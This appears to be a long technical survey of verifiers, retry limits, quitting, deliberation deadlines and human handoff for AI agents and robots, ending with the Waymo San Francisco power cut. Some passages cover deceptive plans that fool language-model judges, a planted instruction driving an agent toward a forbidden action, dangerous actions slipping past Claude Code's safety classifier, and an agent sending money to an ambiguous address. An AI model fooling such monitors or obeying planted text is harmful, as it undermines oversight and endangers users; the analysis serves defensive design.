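Each rejection raises the probability that the task is impossible, from 10% at the start to 27% after one rejection, 55% after two and 80% after three. The selective risk also rises with each attempt, from 2.3% on the first to 4% on the second, 9% on the third and 23% on the fourth. A designer who wants a selective risk of at most 5% on every attempt should therefore stop after two attempts or use a stricter threshold for later ones.

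*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern when language models wrote programs and unit tests checked them. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false acceptances were more likely on the hard tasks that remained. When false acceptances were penalized, further attempts soon helped less and then made results worse.

Tasks can differ in difficulty even more than those in the table. Iyengar cites results for an older language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to a second proposer may not help much either, since another model, Gemma-7B, struggled with largely the same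 problems.

A designer who doesn't know how tasks differ can still use a cruder bound. If a proposer draws each attempt in the same way, the chance of an unsafe commitment within $N$ attempts is at most $N$ times the chance on the first. If that first chance is 1.5%, the chance within three attempts is at most 4.5%, however strongly the errors are related.

### Errors that repeat

The 64% figure assumes that the verifier's errors on successive proposals are independent. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts any plan for 5% of the impossible tasks and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its false acceptance rate on one attempt is still 5%, and the chance of an unsafe commitment after 20 attempts is also 5%. Retrying adds no danger in this case, but it also achieves nothing. A team can find out which case applies by replaying second and third attempts separately from first ones.

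Checking the same plan again is different from drawing a new one, because a plan that fools a verifier once will often fool it again. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote over many checks therefore can't be relied on to remove nearly all errors, as it would if the errors were independent and each check was right more often than not.

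Let $T_k$ be the share of correct answers that a majority of $k$ checks accepts, and $F_k$ the share of wrong ones. Iyengar proves that, with unlimited attempts, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct whenever

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

which means that voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Suppose every safe plan has a 90% chance of passing each check. A third of the unsafe plans are deceptive and pass 70% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. With one check, 11.3% of accepted plans are unsafe if 30% of proposals are. With a majority of very many checks, every safe plan passes, but so does every deceptive one, and the figure rises to 12.5%. The language-model judges met this condition on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions, so a team has to measure it for its own verifier.

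*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that repeated independent checks make a verdict more reliable when the verifier's accuracy has a known margin. It adds that a learned judge's repeated agreement with itself does not establish such a margin, so separate evidence is needed.

### When a stricter verifier causes fewer rejections

Retries also take time and computing power, and rejections affect how many retries the system needs. Gu and Zhu (2026) study this for software agents that call tools in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*. Their verifier tracks the state of the work with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. For example, a human approval is one mark, and deploying software uses it up, so an agent needs a new approval for each deployment.

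The supervisor, a part of the verifier, also rejects any action after which the agent could never finish, or after which an event the supervisor can't control could lead to a forbidden state. A supervisor that rejects only these actions is called maximally permissive. It seems the obvious choice because it is safe and rejects no action unnecessarily.

Gu and Zhu show that this can be a mistake when a rejected agent proposes again. In their "replanning closed loop", each rejection carries a penalty of 1, for one more call to the language model, and leaves the state unchanged. An accepted action carries a penalty from 0 to 1. The total penalty equals the number of calls if that value is 1, and the number of rejections if it is 0.

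In their example, an agent can go to its goal directly or through a room. It proposes entering the room with probability $a$ and the direct route otherwise. The room is safe, but once inside, the agent proposes a forbidden action with probability $b$ and leaves for the goal otherwise. The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room and then rejects the forbidden action every time. A stricter one never lets it in. Counting all calls, the expected totals are

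$$\text{permissive: } 1 + \frac{a}{1-b}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

| Chance of proposing the forbidden action in the room | Permissive, with $a = 0.5$ | Strict, with $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 calls | 2 calls |
| 90% | 6 calls | 2 calls |
| 99% | 51 calls | 2 calls |

As $b$ approaches 1, the permissive supervisor's cost grows without limit, while the strict supervisor's cost stays at 2. An agent might behave this way if it had read a document containing a planted instruction to take the forbidden action.

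When calls are limited, the extra calls cause some tasks to fail. With a limit of 20 calls and $b$ at 99%, the agent runs out of calls in 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor, compared with about one in a million under the strict one.

In this example, entering the room is safe, so all of the strict supervisor's rejections are false, while all of the permissive one's are correct. A team that chose its supervisor by false rejection rate would therefore pick the permissive one, which needs 51 calls. False rejection and false acceptance rates both describe single proposals, and neither reflects which proposals come next.

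The best supervisor in this setting follows a threshold rule. Let $J(M)$ be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state $M$, and $c$ the cost of an accepted action. The supervisor accepts a safe action that leads from $M$ to $M'$ only if

$$c + J(M') \le 1 + J(M).$$

The left side is the cost of accepting the action, and the right side is the cost of rejecting it. If the designer counts all calls, $c$ is 1 and the rule accepts an action only if it doesn't increase the expected number of calls still to come. In the example, the agent may enter the room only when $b \le a$. The rule resembles the optimal-stopping rule for replanning, except that here a safe action can be worth rejecting because of where it leads.

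Computing $J$ requires an estimate of how often the agent proposes each action. A bad estimate can't make the system unsafe, because the rule only removes actions from those the permissive supervisor allows. But a bad estimate can make the system slow. If the agent really proposes $a$ 99% of the time and $b$ 1% of the time, but the designer estimates 50% and 99%, the rule picks the strict supervisor, which needs 100 calls on average instead of 2.

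### The release agent

Gu and Zhu apply this to an agent that releases software. It writes a patch, runs tests and a security scan in either order, gets a person's approval, and then starts the rollout. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and nothing may go live during a freeze.

In the first design, a rollout finished on its own once it had started. If an incident occurred before it finished, the supervisor could do nothing, so no safe supervisor could allow any release. Gu and Zhu fixed this by adding a separate publishing step that the supervisor can reject. A rollout that meets a freeze now waits until the freeze ends, or the agent discards it. No retry rule could have solved this problem, because the fault was in the deployment process.

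The threshold rule affects the order of the two checks. Suppose that after the tests but before the scan, each of the agent's proposals has probability $h$ of being a request to deploy. The verifier rejects these requests because nobody has approved the release, and the agent tries again until it proposes the scan. This takes $1/(1-h)$ proposals on average, or 10 when $h$ is 90%. If the scan comes first, the agent doesn't make premature requests. It then needs an average of $1/0.85$ proposals, or about 1.2, to get to the tests, because 15% of its proposals are unusable.

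Making the scan go first has its own cost. At the start, the agent proposes each check 42.5% of the time, so waiting for the scan takes $1/0.425$ proposals. Forcing the order is therefore worthwhile only if

$$\frac{1}{1-h} - \frac{1}{0.85} > \frac{1}{0.425}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad h > \frac{43}{60} \approx 72\%.$$

At $h = 90\%$, premature requests add 4.4 rejections per release under the permissive supervisor and 1.2 if the scan must go first. At $h = 98\%$, they add 24.4 under the permissive supervisor and still add 1.2 if the scan must go first. Changing the order gains nothing if the agent is equally impatient after either check.

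All of these costs assume that the proposer doesn't adapt. After a rejection, the agent draws again from the same probabilities, and the verifier doesn't tell it which actions would pass. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real language model may change its proposals, repeat the rejected one every time, or abandon the task. In the example, the room would be harmless to an agent that learned from its first rejection, but an agent that kept repeating the rejected action would never leave. The 43/60 threshold depends on this assumption, but safety doesn't. Gu and Zhu tested the verifier with a script in place of a language model, so the probabilities are illustrative. The script triggered no unauthorised deployments and finished every task, and the verifier rejected about 1.5 well-meant but early proposals per run.

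### Letting the cause decide the response

The response to a rejection should depend on the reason for it. Asking the planner for another proposal helps only if the rejected one was bad by chance. The planner will keep guessing if the instruction was ambiguous, and keep failing if it lacks the skill.

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | Other samples pass | Use another sample |
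| Ambiguous task | Plans for different readings all look right | Ask which one the person meant |
| Planner lacks the skill | No sample passes | Ask for help, then retrain |
| Impossible request | An object is missing or the request contradicts the map | Decline and explain |

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system for robot arms that handles the first three causes. The robot's policy generates ten candidate plans. A learned model of the world predicts each plan's outcome, and a vision-language model describes that outcome in a sentence. The system merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above", then the vision-language model rates how likely each option is to be right.

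Conformal calibration then sets the cut-off, as in KnowNo, with 80 calibration tasks and a target of 85%. If one plan remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks a question and uses the answer to rate them again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements by remote control.

Drawing ten plans before deciding helps separate bad luck from lack of skill. If the draws are independent, a policy that gets one plan in three right would fail ten times in a row only about 2% of the time. But a policy that gets one in ten right would fail all ten 35% of the time, so rejecting all ten plans doesn't prove that the policy lacks the skill.

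KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it picks. Yuan and colleagues' system drops that assumption and also changes how the options are rated. If a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on their dominant-hand side, the policy might generate ten plans that all use the right-hand hole. A model that rates the options directly tends to pick that hole. In Yuan and colleagues' system, the model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then rates the options under each. The chance that the user is left-handed then counts towards "none of the above".

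They tested a real arm on placing a cup in one of two bins, with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions.

| Method | Success, clear | Success, ambiguous | Wrong action, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated verifier that asks | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| The same, after retraining | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration and questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, where wrong actions fell from eight trials in 20 to two. Retraining added a small second network, trained on people's corrections, that adjusts the original policy. This raised success further, but wrong actions rose from two to four because the robot stopped asking for help with its movements. With only 20 trials, the rise could be chance. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after retraining because the old calibration examples came from a different policy.

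When the robot asked for help only if no plan worked, people had to intervene during 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. These figures favor systems that ask many questions, because each question counts as one step, but they also leave out the effort of constant watching. In a harder task, inserting a block, asking only when no plan worked had almost no advantage over a watching person (5% against 6%). The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct, and results fell slightly short of the target in tasks that needed precise contact.

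*Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) also covers impossible requests. Before a home robot plans, a language model scores the instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, missing objects and contradictions with the map. The system rejects the instruction if the missing-object score is above 0.80 or the contradiction score is above 0.85, and asks a question if the ambiguity score is above 0.40. It uses a weighted average of the three scores to decide the remaining cases.

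Each score needs its own limit because an average can hide the cause of a problem. If someone sends the robot to a piano that doesn't exist, the missing-object score might be 0.9 and the others 0. The average is then 0.36, so the robot would only ask a question.

On 206 instructions, the system asked about 88% of the ambiguous ones and rejected 97% of the contradictory ones, while a plain language-model planner asked about 78% and rejected 87%. But on tasks with several steps, the system produced a correct plan 42.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the plain planner. Over all the instructions, the system chose correctly between executing, asking and rejecting 84% of the time, compared with 85% for the plain planner.

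Caution explains only part of the loss that Sobczak and colleagues attribute to it. Of the 61 multi-step tasks, the system declined or questioned 17 and planned 18 wrongly, while the plain planner declined or questioned 4 and planned 8 wrongly. Ten of the system's 23 extra failures were therefore bad plans that it went ahead with.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a verifier with retries on a large scale. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It doesn't review actions that only read, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo through version control.

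The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second runs only if the first blocks. It gets the same input but has time to reason, and it can overturn the block. Both stages judge the agent's actions without access to its explanations or tool results.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
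|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage overturned about 95% of the false rejections, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worthwhile only if missing one were less than about 780 times as bad as a false rejection. That condition seems to hold for a messy edit but not for the loss of a production database. Anthropic says the mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

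The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

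When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. A false rejection therefore usually means one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

These limits fit the error rates. At a false rejection rate of 0.4%, three independent false rejections in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so three rejections in a row almost certainly have a common cause. Either the agent keeps proposing something dangerous or the classifier keeps misjudging something harmless, and a person can tell which. Reaching 20 false rejections would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Dangerous actions can still get through before either limit is reached. If an agent proposed three dangerous actions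 and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through 43% of the time.

Gu and Zhu assume that the proposer doesn't adapt, but an agent that is told why its proposal was rejected can. The reason should make its next proposal better, and their calculations would leave out that improvement. The error rates for first proposals may also not apply to later ones, and Anthropic's published figures don't report the two separately.

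According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default. The default classifier is a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, so its error rates may differ from those of Sonnet 4.6 in the table. If the server that reviews an action returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Letting the agent quit

An agent can also stop before any verifier rejects its plan. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this with 12 language models on 144 tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A language model simulated the tools and graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

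Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting. The second said the agent could quit at any time. The third said it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely, unless it had a safe action available or could safely find out more.

Merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17 on average. In the paper's illustration of the Bitcoin task, an agent with the option notices two addresses but still sends the money to the first. The explicit instruction raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

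| Model | Tasks quit | Safety before | Safety after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The averages combine two groups with different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open models gained 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, and most of them rarely quit. The large average safety gain therefore came mostly from the proprietary models, while the average helpfulness loss was small partly because the open models offset it.

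The safety score also favours quitting, because an agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full 3 points. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of tasks before calling any tool and scored its usual average on the rest, its safety score would have been about 2.45, higher than the 2.22 it achieved. The same calculation for GPT-5, using its own quit rate, gives 1.93, lower than its actual 2.11. The study had no random control, so the small drop in helpfulness is better evidence that the agents chose sensibly when to quit.

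Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible here, because every task left out something important and the simulator made trouble more likely. On ordinary tasks, the same instruction would probably cause more false rejections, which the study didn't measure. The study used a single simulated benchmark, and the grader, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the models under test. Bonagiri and colleagues also describe quitting as a coarse response. In the Bitcoin task, the useful part is the question the agent asks as it stops. Once the user picks an address, the agent can finish the job.

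## How long the system may deliberate

Checking a plan, making a new one and asking a question all take time. Meanwhile the machine either keeps following its old plan or stands still, and its surroundings change. The result of a check can therefore be wrong by the time the machine acts on it, even if it was correct for the situation that was checked.

The classic rule for when to stop deliberating comes from game-playing programs. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a search as a decision with its own costs and benefits. In the procedure given by Russell (2013) in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, the program keeps running the computation with the highest expected net value, which is the expected improvement in its move minus the cost of computing. When no computation has a positive net value, the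 program makes the move that looks best. A computation has value only if it could change the choice of move. In Othello, a program using this rule beat a standard six-level search six games to two while examining about one-sixtieth as many positions.

To estimate these values, Russell and Wefald assumed that the program would move after just one more computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) points out that this assumption tends to stop the search too early, because changing the choice often takes several computations. Suppose a car rates route A 10 points above route B, and each of two calculations could raise B by 8 points. Neither can change the choice alone, so the one-step estimate gives each a value of zero, even though together they could put B ahead by 6.

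Hay and colleagues also prove that if every computation costs $c$, the best policy runs on average at most

$$\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{c}$$

computations. If knowing everything would save 40 seconds and each computation takes 2 seconds, the limit is 20.

A fixed penalty on deliberation time suits a board game better than a moving robot, for which one more second may be harmless or cause a crash. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) gives the example of Tetris, where a model can compare positions at length while a piece is high up, but must leave enough time to move the piece before it lands. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes an agent that runs two language models in parallel. One plans at length, and the other produces a move before each game update.

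### Approvals that expire

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, study approvals that are correct when the verifier checks an action but wrong when the system executes it. They measure an approval's age from the observation behind it, not from the verdict. If $\Delta$ is the total delay and $T$ the time between control steps, the age in steps is

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\Delta}{T} \right\rceil.$$

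With a delay of 2 seconds and a control step every 0.25 seconds, the action runs eight steps after the observation.

Shraga and colleagues used recorded runs of five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, to re-evaluate approved actions eight steps later. Depending on the system, 3.4% to 24.7% of the approvals that had initially been correct were no longer correct. A faster verifier would not always help, because in two of the systems the correct verdict on a proposed action changed about 48% of the time after a single step and hardly more often after eight. In a simulated online marketplace, however, the verdict changed 16.5% of the time after one step and 32.7% after eight.

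Their remedy gives each approval an expiry time, roughly the distance to the safety limit divided by the recent change per step. Suppose a network's packet loss must stay at or below 10%, is now 6%, and has recently changed by 1 percentage point per step. The approval then lasts four steps. If the action would run after eight steps, the system uses its fallback instead.

This method reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. On the sensor network, its average reward was −960, the same as acting on every approval, whereas rejecting all approvals above a fixed age lowered the reward to −1,200. The expiry time is only an estimate, because a sudden jump can exceed the recent rate of change. The experiment started from perfect verdicts, so it doesn't show how well the method works with a language model as the verifier.

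### How a more accurate verifier can cause more harm

Suppose a planner makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are unsafe. A fast verifier takes 0.2 seconds and accepts 10% of the unsafe ones, while a slow verifier takes 2 seconds and accepts 2% of them. Both accept every safe proposal, but about 2% of the safe actions become unsafe with each second of delay because people and objects move.

| Harmful actions | Fast verifier | Slow verifier |
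|---|---|---|
| Unsafe when checked | 10 | 2 |
| Safe when checked, unsafe when executed | 3.6 | 36 |
| Total | 13.6 | 38 |

The slow verifier makes one-fifth as many errors but causes nearly three times as much harm. A test on saved scenes would favour the slow verifier because it would measure only the first row. The slow verifier is safer only if fewer than about 0.5% of safe actions become unsafe per second. Stopping the machine during each check would remove the danger from its own motion but not from the movement of other people, and would add 33 minutes over 1,000 decisions.

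### Braking before the answer arrives

Language models can take much longer than 2 seconds to answer. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, Iqbal (2026) simulated a robot that drives through a building and uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to interpret corridor signs and delivery requests. When the model answers immediately, the robot enters a closed corridor in about a quarter of missions. Full reasoning reduces this to about 1%, but an answer can take most of a minute on the robot's onboard computer.

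The robot follows its current plan while the model reasons, but only until a staleness deadline. The robot finds this deadline, which is the last moment when it can still switch safely to braking.

1. It considers starting to brake after 0, 0.2, 0.4 seconds and so on, up to 10 seconds.
2. For each of these times, it simulates following the plan until then and braking to a stop.
3. It widens the simulated path to allow for its own tracking errors, and surrounds each pedestrian's predicted position with a disc that grows with time.
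4. It rejects the braking time if the widened path comes too close to a wall or overlaps a disc while the robot is still moving.
5. The latest braking time that passes becomes the deadline. If none passes, the robot brakes at once.

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s and needs 1 second and 0.5 m to stop. A pedestrian is standing 6 m ahead, after allowing for the size of both bodies. The two margins together start at 0.5 m and grow by 0.5 m per second. If the robot starts braking after $s$ seconds, it stops after $s+1$ seconds, having travelled $s+0.5$ metres. It therefore needs

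$$(s+0.5) + 0.5 + 0.5(s+1) \le 6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s \le 3.$$

If the margins stayed at 0.5 m, the deadline would be 5 seconds. Growing uncertainty about where everyone will be shortens it to 3 seconds.

Conformal calibration sets both margins. It uses the worst prediction error from each calibration scene, so each margin covers a whole stretch of driving. If each margin fails in at most 5% of cases, a new stretch has at least a 90% chance of staying within both. When the robot starts waiting, it already has a way to stop, as with gatekeeper's committed backup trajectories. A clock triggers the braking, so this guarantee doesn't depend on how long the model takes or whether it responds at all.

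Once the model's output arrives, a planner builds a new route, which the robot must also check while moving. The robot schedules the switch for a fixed time after the output arrives, estimates the range of positions and speeds it could have by then, and checks the route from each combination of the extreme values. If the check finishes too late, the old deadline still applies.

### Certifying how much the model may reason

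The deadline limits collisions, but the robot could still arrive late or at the wrong place. Iqbal therefore tested each reasoning policy, such as a limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), on 1,500 simulated missions and counted three kinds of loss.

| Loss | Definition | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Close call | The robot hits something while moving, or comes within 10 cm | 3% |
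| Wrong decision | It enters a closed corridor or fails a delivery | 5% |
| Late arrival | It exceeds the time limit or never finishes | 10% |

If $n_i$ missions have loss $i$ and the acceptable rate is $\gamma_i$, the test calculates

$$p_i = P\big[\text{Binomial}(1500, \gamma_i) \le n_i\big],$$

the chance of seeing so few losses if the true rate were exactly $\gamma_i$. A policy passes only if all three values are at most 0.05/9, or about 0.56%. For wrong decisions, this allows about 53 in 1,500 missions, or 3.5%, although the acceptable rate is 5%. Iqbal fixed seven policies in advance, so the chance that any policy with an unacceptable rate passes is at most seven times 0.56%, or 3.9%.

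On delivery missions, full reasoning cut the rate of wrong decisions from 37% to 2%. In one comparison, on a desktop computer with a 256-token limit, the system had 64% fewer late arrivals on sign missions when it drove until the deadline instead of stopping to reason.

How much reasoning the robot had time for depended on the computer's speed. Full reasoning passed on the desktop, at 39 tokens per second, and on the idle onboard computer, at 10. When the onboard computer also had to process camera images, its speed fell to 5.9 tokens per second and too many missions finished late. At that speed, only the 256-token limit passed for signs. For deliveries, three rules that set a separate limit for each request passed, and the limit was nearly always 640 tokens. Immediate answers failed at every speed.

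The robot never hit anything while moving, but in 23% of missions a pedestrian walked into it after it had stopped, much as traffic can hit a car stopped in a live lane. That figure is probably too high, because the simulated pedestrians never gave way, whereas real people usually walk around a stationary robot. These contacts don't count as any of the three losses, so a policy can pass the test even if they are common.

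Iqbal also ran 600 live missions, in which the onboard computer ran the language model and controlled the simulated robot in real time, and then replayed them offline. In 32 missions, the live run, the replay or both had a loss, and in 24 of these the two matched on all three losses. Contacts with the stopped robot were more common in the live missions (32%) than in the replays (27%). The live robot stopped more often because its timed check rejected two to seven times as many new routes.

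### A slow planner with a fast verifier

A slow model can also plan far ahead while a faster one checks the plan as the robot carries it out. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for robot arms, called SV-VLA. Its planner is a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The planner produces 64 steps at a time, along with a numerical summary of the scene and task.

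A small verifier uses this summary and the latest camera image to predict what the next action should be. It measures the difference between its prediction and the planned action on a scale from 0 to 1. If the difference exceeds 0.2, the robot discards the rest of the plan and the large model makes a new one. A planning call takes 1.373 seconds, while a check takes 0.081 seconds.

The table gives averages over three sets of simulated tasks.

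| Method | Success | Speed | Planning calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-step plans, no verifier | 96.0% | 1.00 | 14.5 |
| 64-step plans, no verifier | 79.5% | 3.15 | 4.2 |
| 64-step plans with verifier (SV-VLA) | 90.9% | 2.17 | 6.7 |

The verifier recovered about two-thirds of the success lost by planning further ahead, and kept much of the extra speed. It raised the success rate of 64-step plans from 77.2% to 95.3% when objects varied, but only from 93.2% to 94.4% when goals varied. With varied goals, the speedup over 8-step plans also fell from 2.78x to 1.56x.

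Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system on a third set of tasks, which varied object positions. The full system succeeded 83.0% of the time. Success fell to 73.7% without the planner's summary and to 63.7% without the current image. The second figure is lower than the 68.0% for 64-step plans with no verifier, even though the robot replanned more often. When the arm executed the verifier's own predictions instead of replanning, success was only 15.5%, because the small model could detect that a plan had gone wrong but was far too weak to control the arm.

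On the same tasks, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 left success almost unchanged, at 83.1%, and reduced the speed from 2.49 to 2.17 times that of 8-step plans. Raising it to 0.4 instead increased the speed only to 2.60 times and lowered success to 77.4%.

Wang and colleagues describe a check at every step, but their tests averaged only 13.3 checks per task. Tasks with 8-step plans lasted more than 100 steps, so the robot apparently took most steps without a check. More frequent checks might catch more errors, but they would reduce the speed advantage.

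*SAVE-WAM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) hides the delay by checking the next segment of a plan while the arm executes the current one. The check causes no pause if it takes no longer than the current segment. The paper also compares verifiers on hanging up a mug. With the most accurate verifier, which generated a complete new plan for comparison, the robot succeeded 40% of the time and took 184 seconds on average. A one-step check that needed less computation gave 38% success in an average of 162 seconds, and running that check ahead of time reduced the average to 139 seconds with the same success rate. On a real robot, the system put a cube on a plate in 28.5 seconds, compared with 44.1 seconds for a robot that paused to make each plan. Both succeeded 90% of the time.

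A verifier also helps by choosing when to replan. *CheckVLA* (2026) compares replanning at regular intervals with replanning when a verifier detects a problem, using the same average number of planning calls. The verifier's timing alone improved the result by 3.9 points.

### Thinking before the robot moves

Deliberation is usually safer before a robot starts moving. The system in *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) assesses each task once, before the arm's first action. It measures how far the camera image and instruction are from those of tasks the robot has completed successfully. A small network then uses this distance to choose whether to act, think or abstain.

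The robot acts if the task is familiar, abstains if it is very unfamiliar, and thinks if it is in between. Thinking means that the robot's vision-language model describes the objects and their positions, works out subgoals and adds this information to the instruction. The system then measures the distance again, and the robot acts if the task now looks familiar and abstains otherwise. The robot thinks at most once per task. The assessment delays the first action by 0.523 seconds if the robot acts directly and by 1.612 seconds if it thinks first.

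In 1,440 simulated runs with two robot policies, the system abstained 682 times, and 641 of those runs (94%) would have failed. Abstaining at random would have been right only about 56% of the time, the policies' failure rate without the system. The system also added 71 successes overall. On a real arm, 34 of 40 abstentions prevented a failure, and success on partly unfamiliar tasks rose from 37% to 50%. The average time spent running the model fell from 171 to 71 seconds, because the robot no longer spent minutes on tasks it couldn't do.

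Izzo and colleagues' system can't react if a person moves an object halfway through a task, because it doesn't repeat the assessment. Repeating it during the movement would bring back the problem of stale verdicts, since at ten control steps per second even the shorter delay of 0.523 seconds would last more than five steps.

### Acting before the plan is complete

Sometimes a system has to act before it has a complete plan. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that should get out of the way of a truck reversing towards it before planning its route. A robot cooking dinner can also put water on to boil before it has planned the rest of the meal.

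Their planner compares its chance of meeting the deadline if it starts a particular action now with its chance if it only keeps planning. Suppose these are 70% and 50%. Another step of planning might reveal a better action. If taking that step and then choosing gives a 75% chance, the planner should take it. This is Russell and Wefald's rule, with the chance of success as the value.

In practice, the estimates are too rough for such an exact comparison, so the planner starts an action only if doing so raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set margin and it has explored at least ten states that could follow from the action. In tests based on a robot logistics competition, when the computer was slow, this rule solved more problems than waiting for a complete plan. The advantage shrank as the computer got faster, and a planner that can finish before the deadline may do better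 by waiting.

*A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) notes that acting early is riskiest when actions are irreversible. A cooking robot can turn off the stove if its plan changes, but it can't uncook a fish, so it should plan more of the meal before it starts frying.

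## Handing the decision to a person

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a taxi could also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it should go, and the taxis sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some waited at intersections for a reply and added to the congestion.

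Most methods so far that ask for help assume a person will answer promptly and correctly. In practice, few people are available, and they take time to answer and make mistakes. A system may also need them most when many other systems do too.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. A car waits for an answer after sending a request, so delayed answers left some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

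The fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once.

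Even a few badly placed cars can do harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and that others blocked fire crews and buses. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Reports from the public and city staff peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension didn't remove the cars already on the streets. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

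Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). San Francisco asked regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size, and joint exercises to test them.

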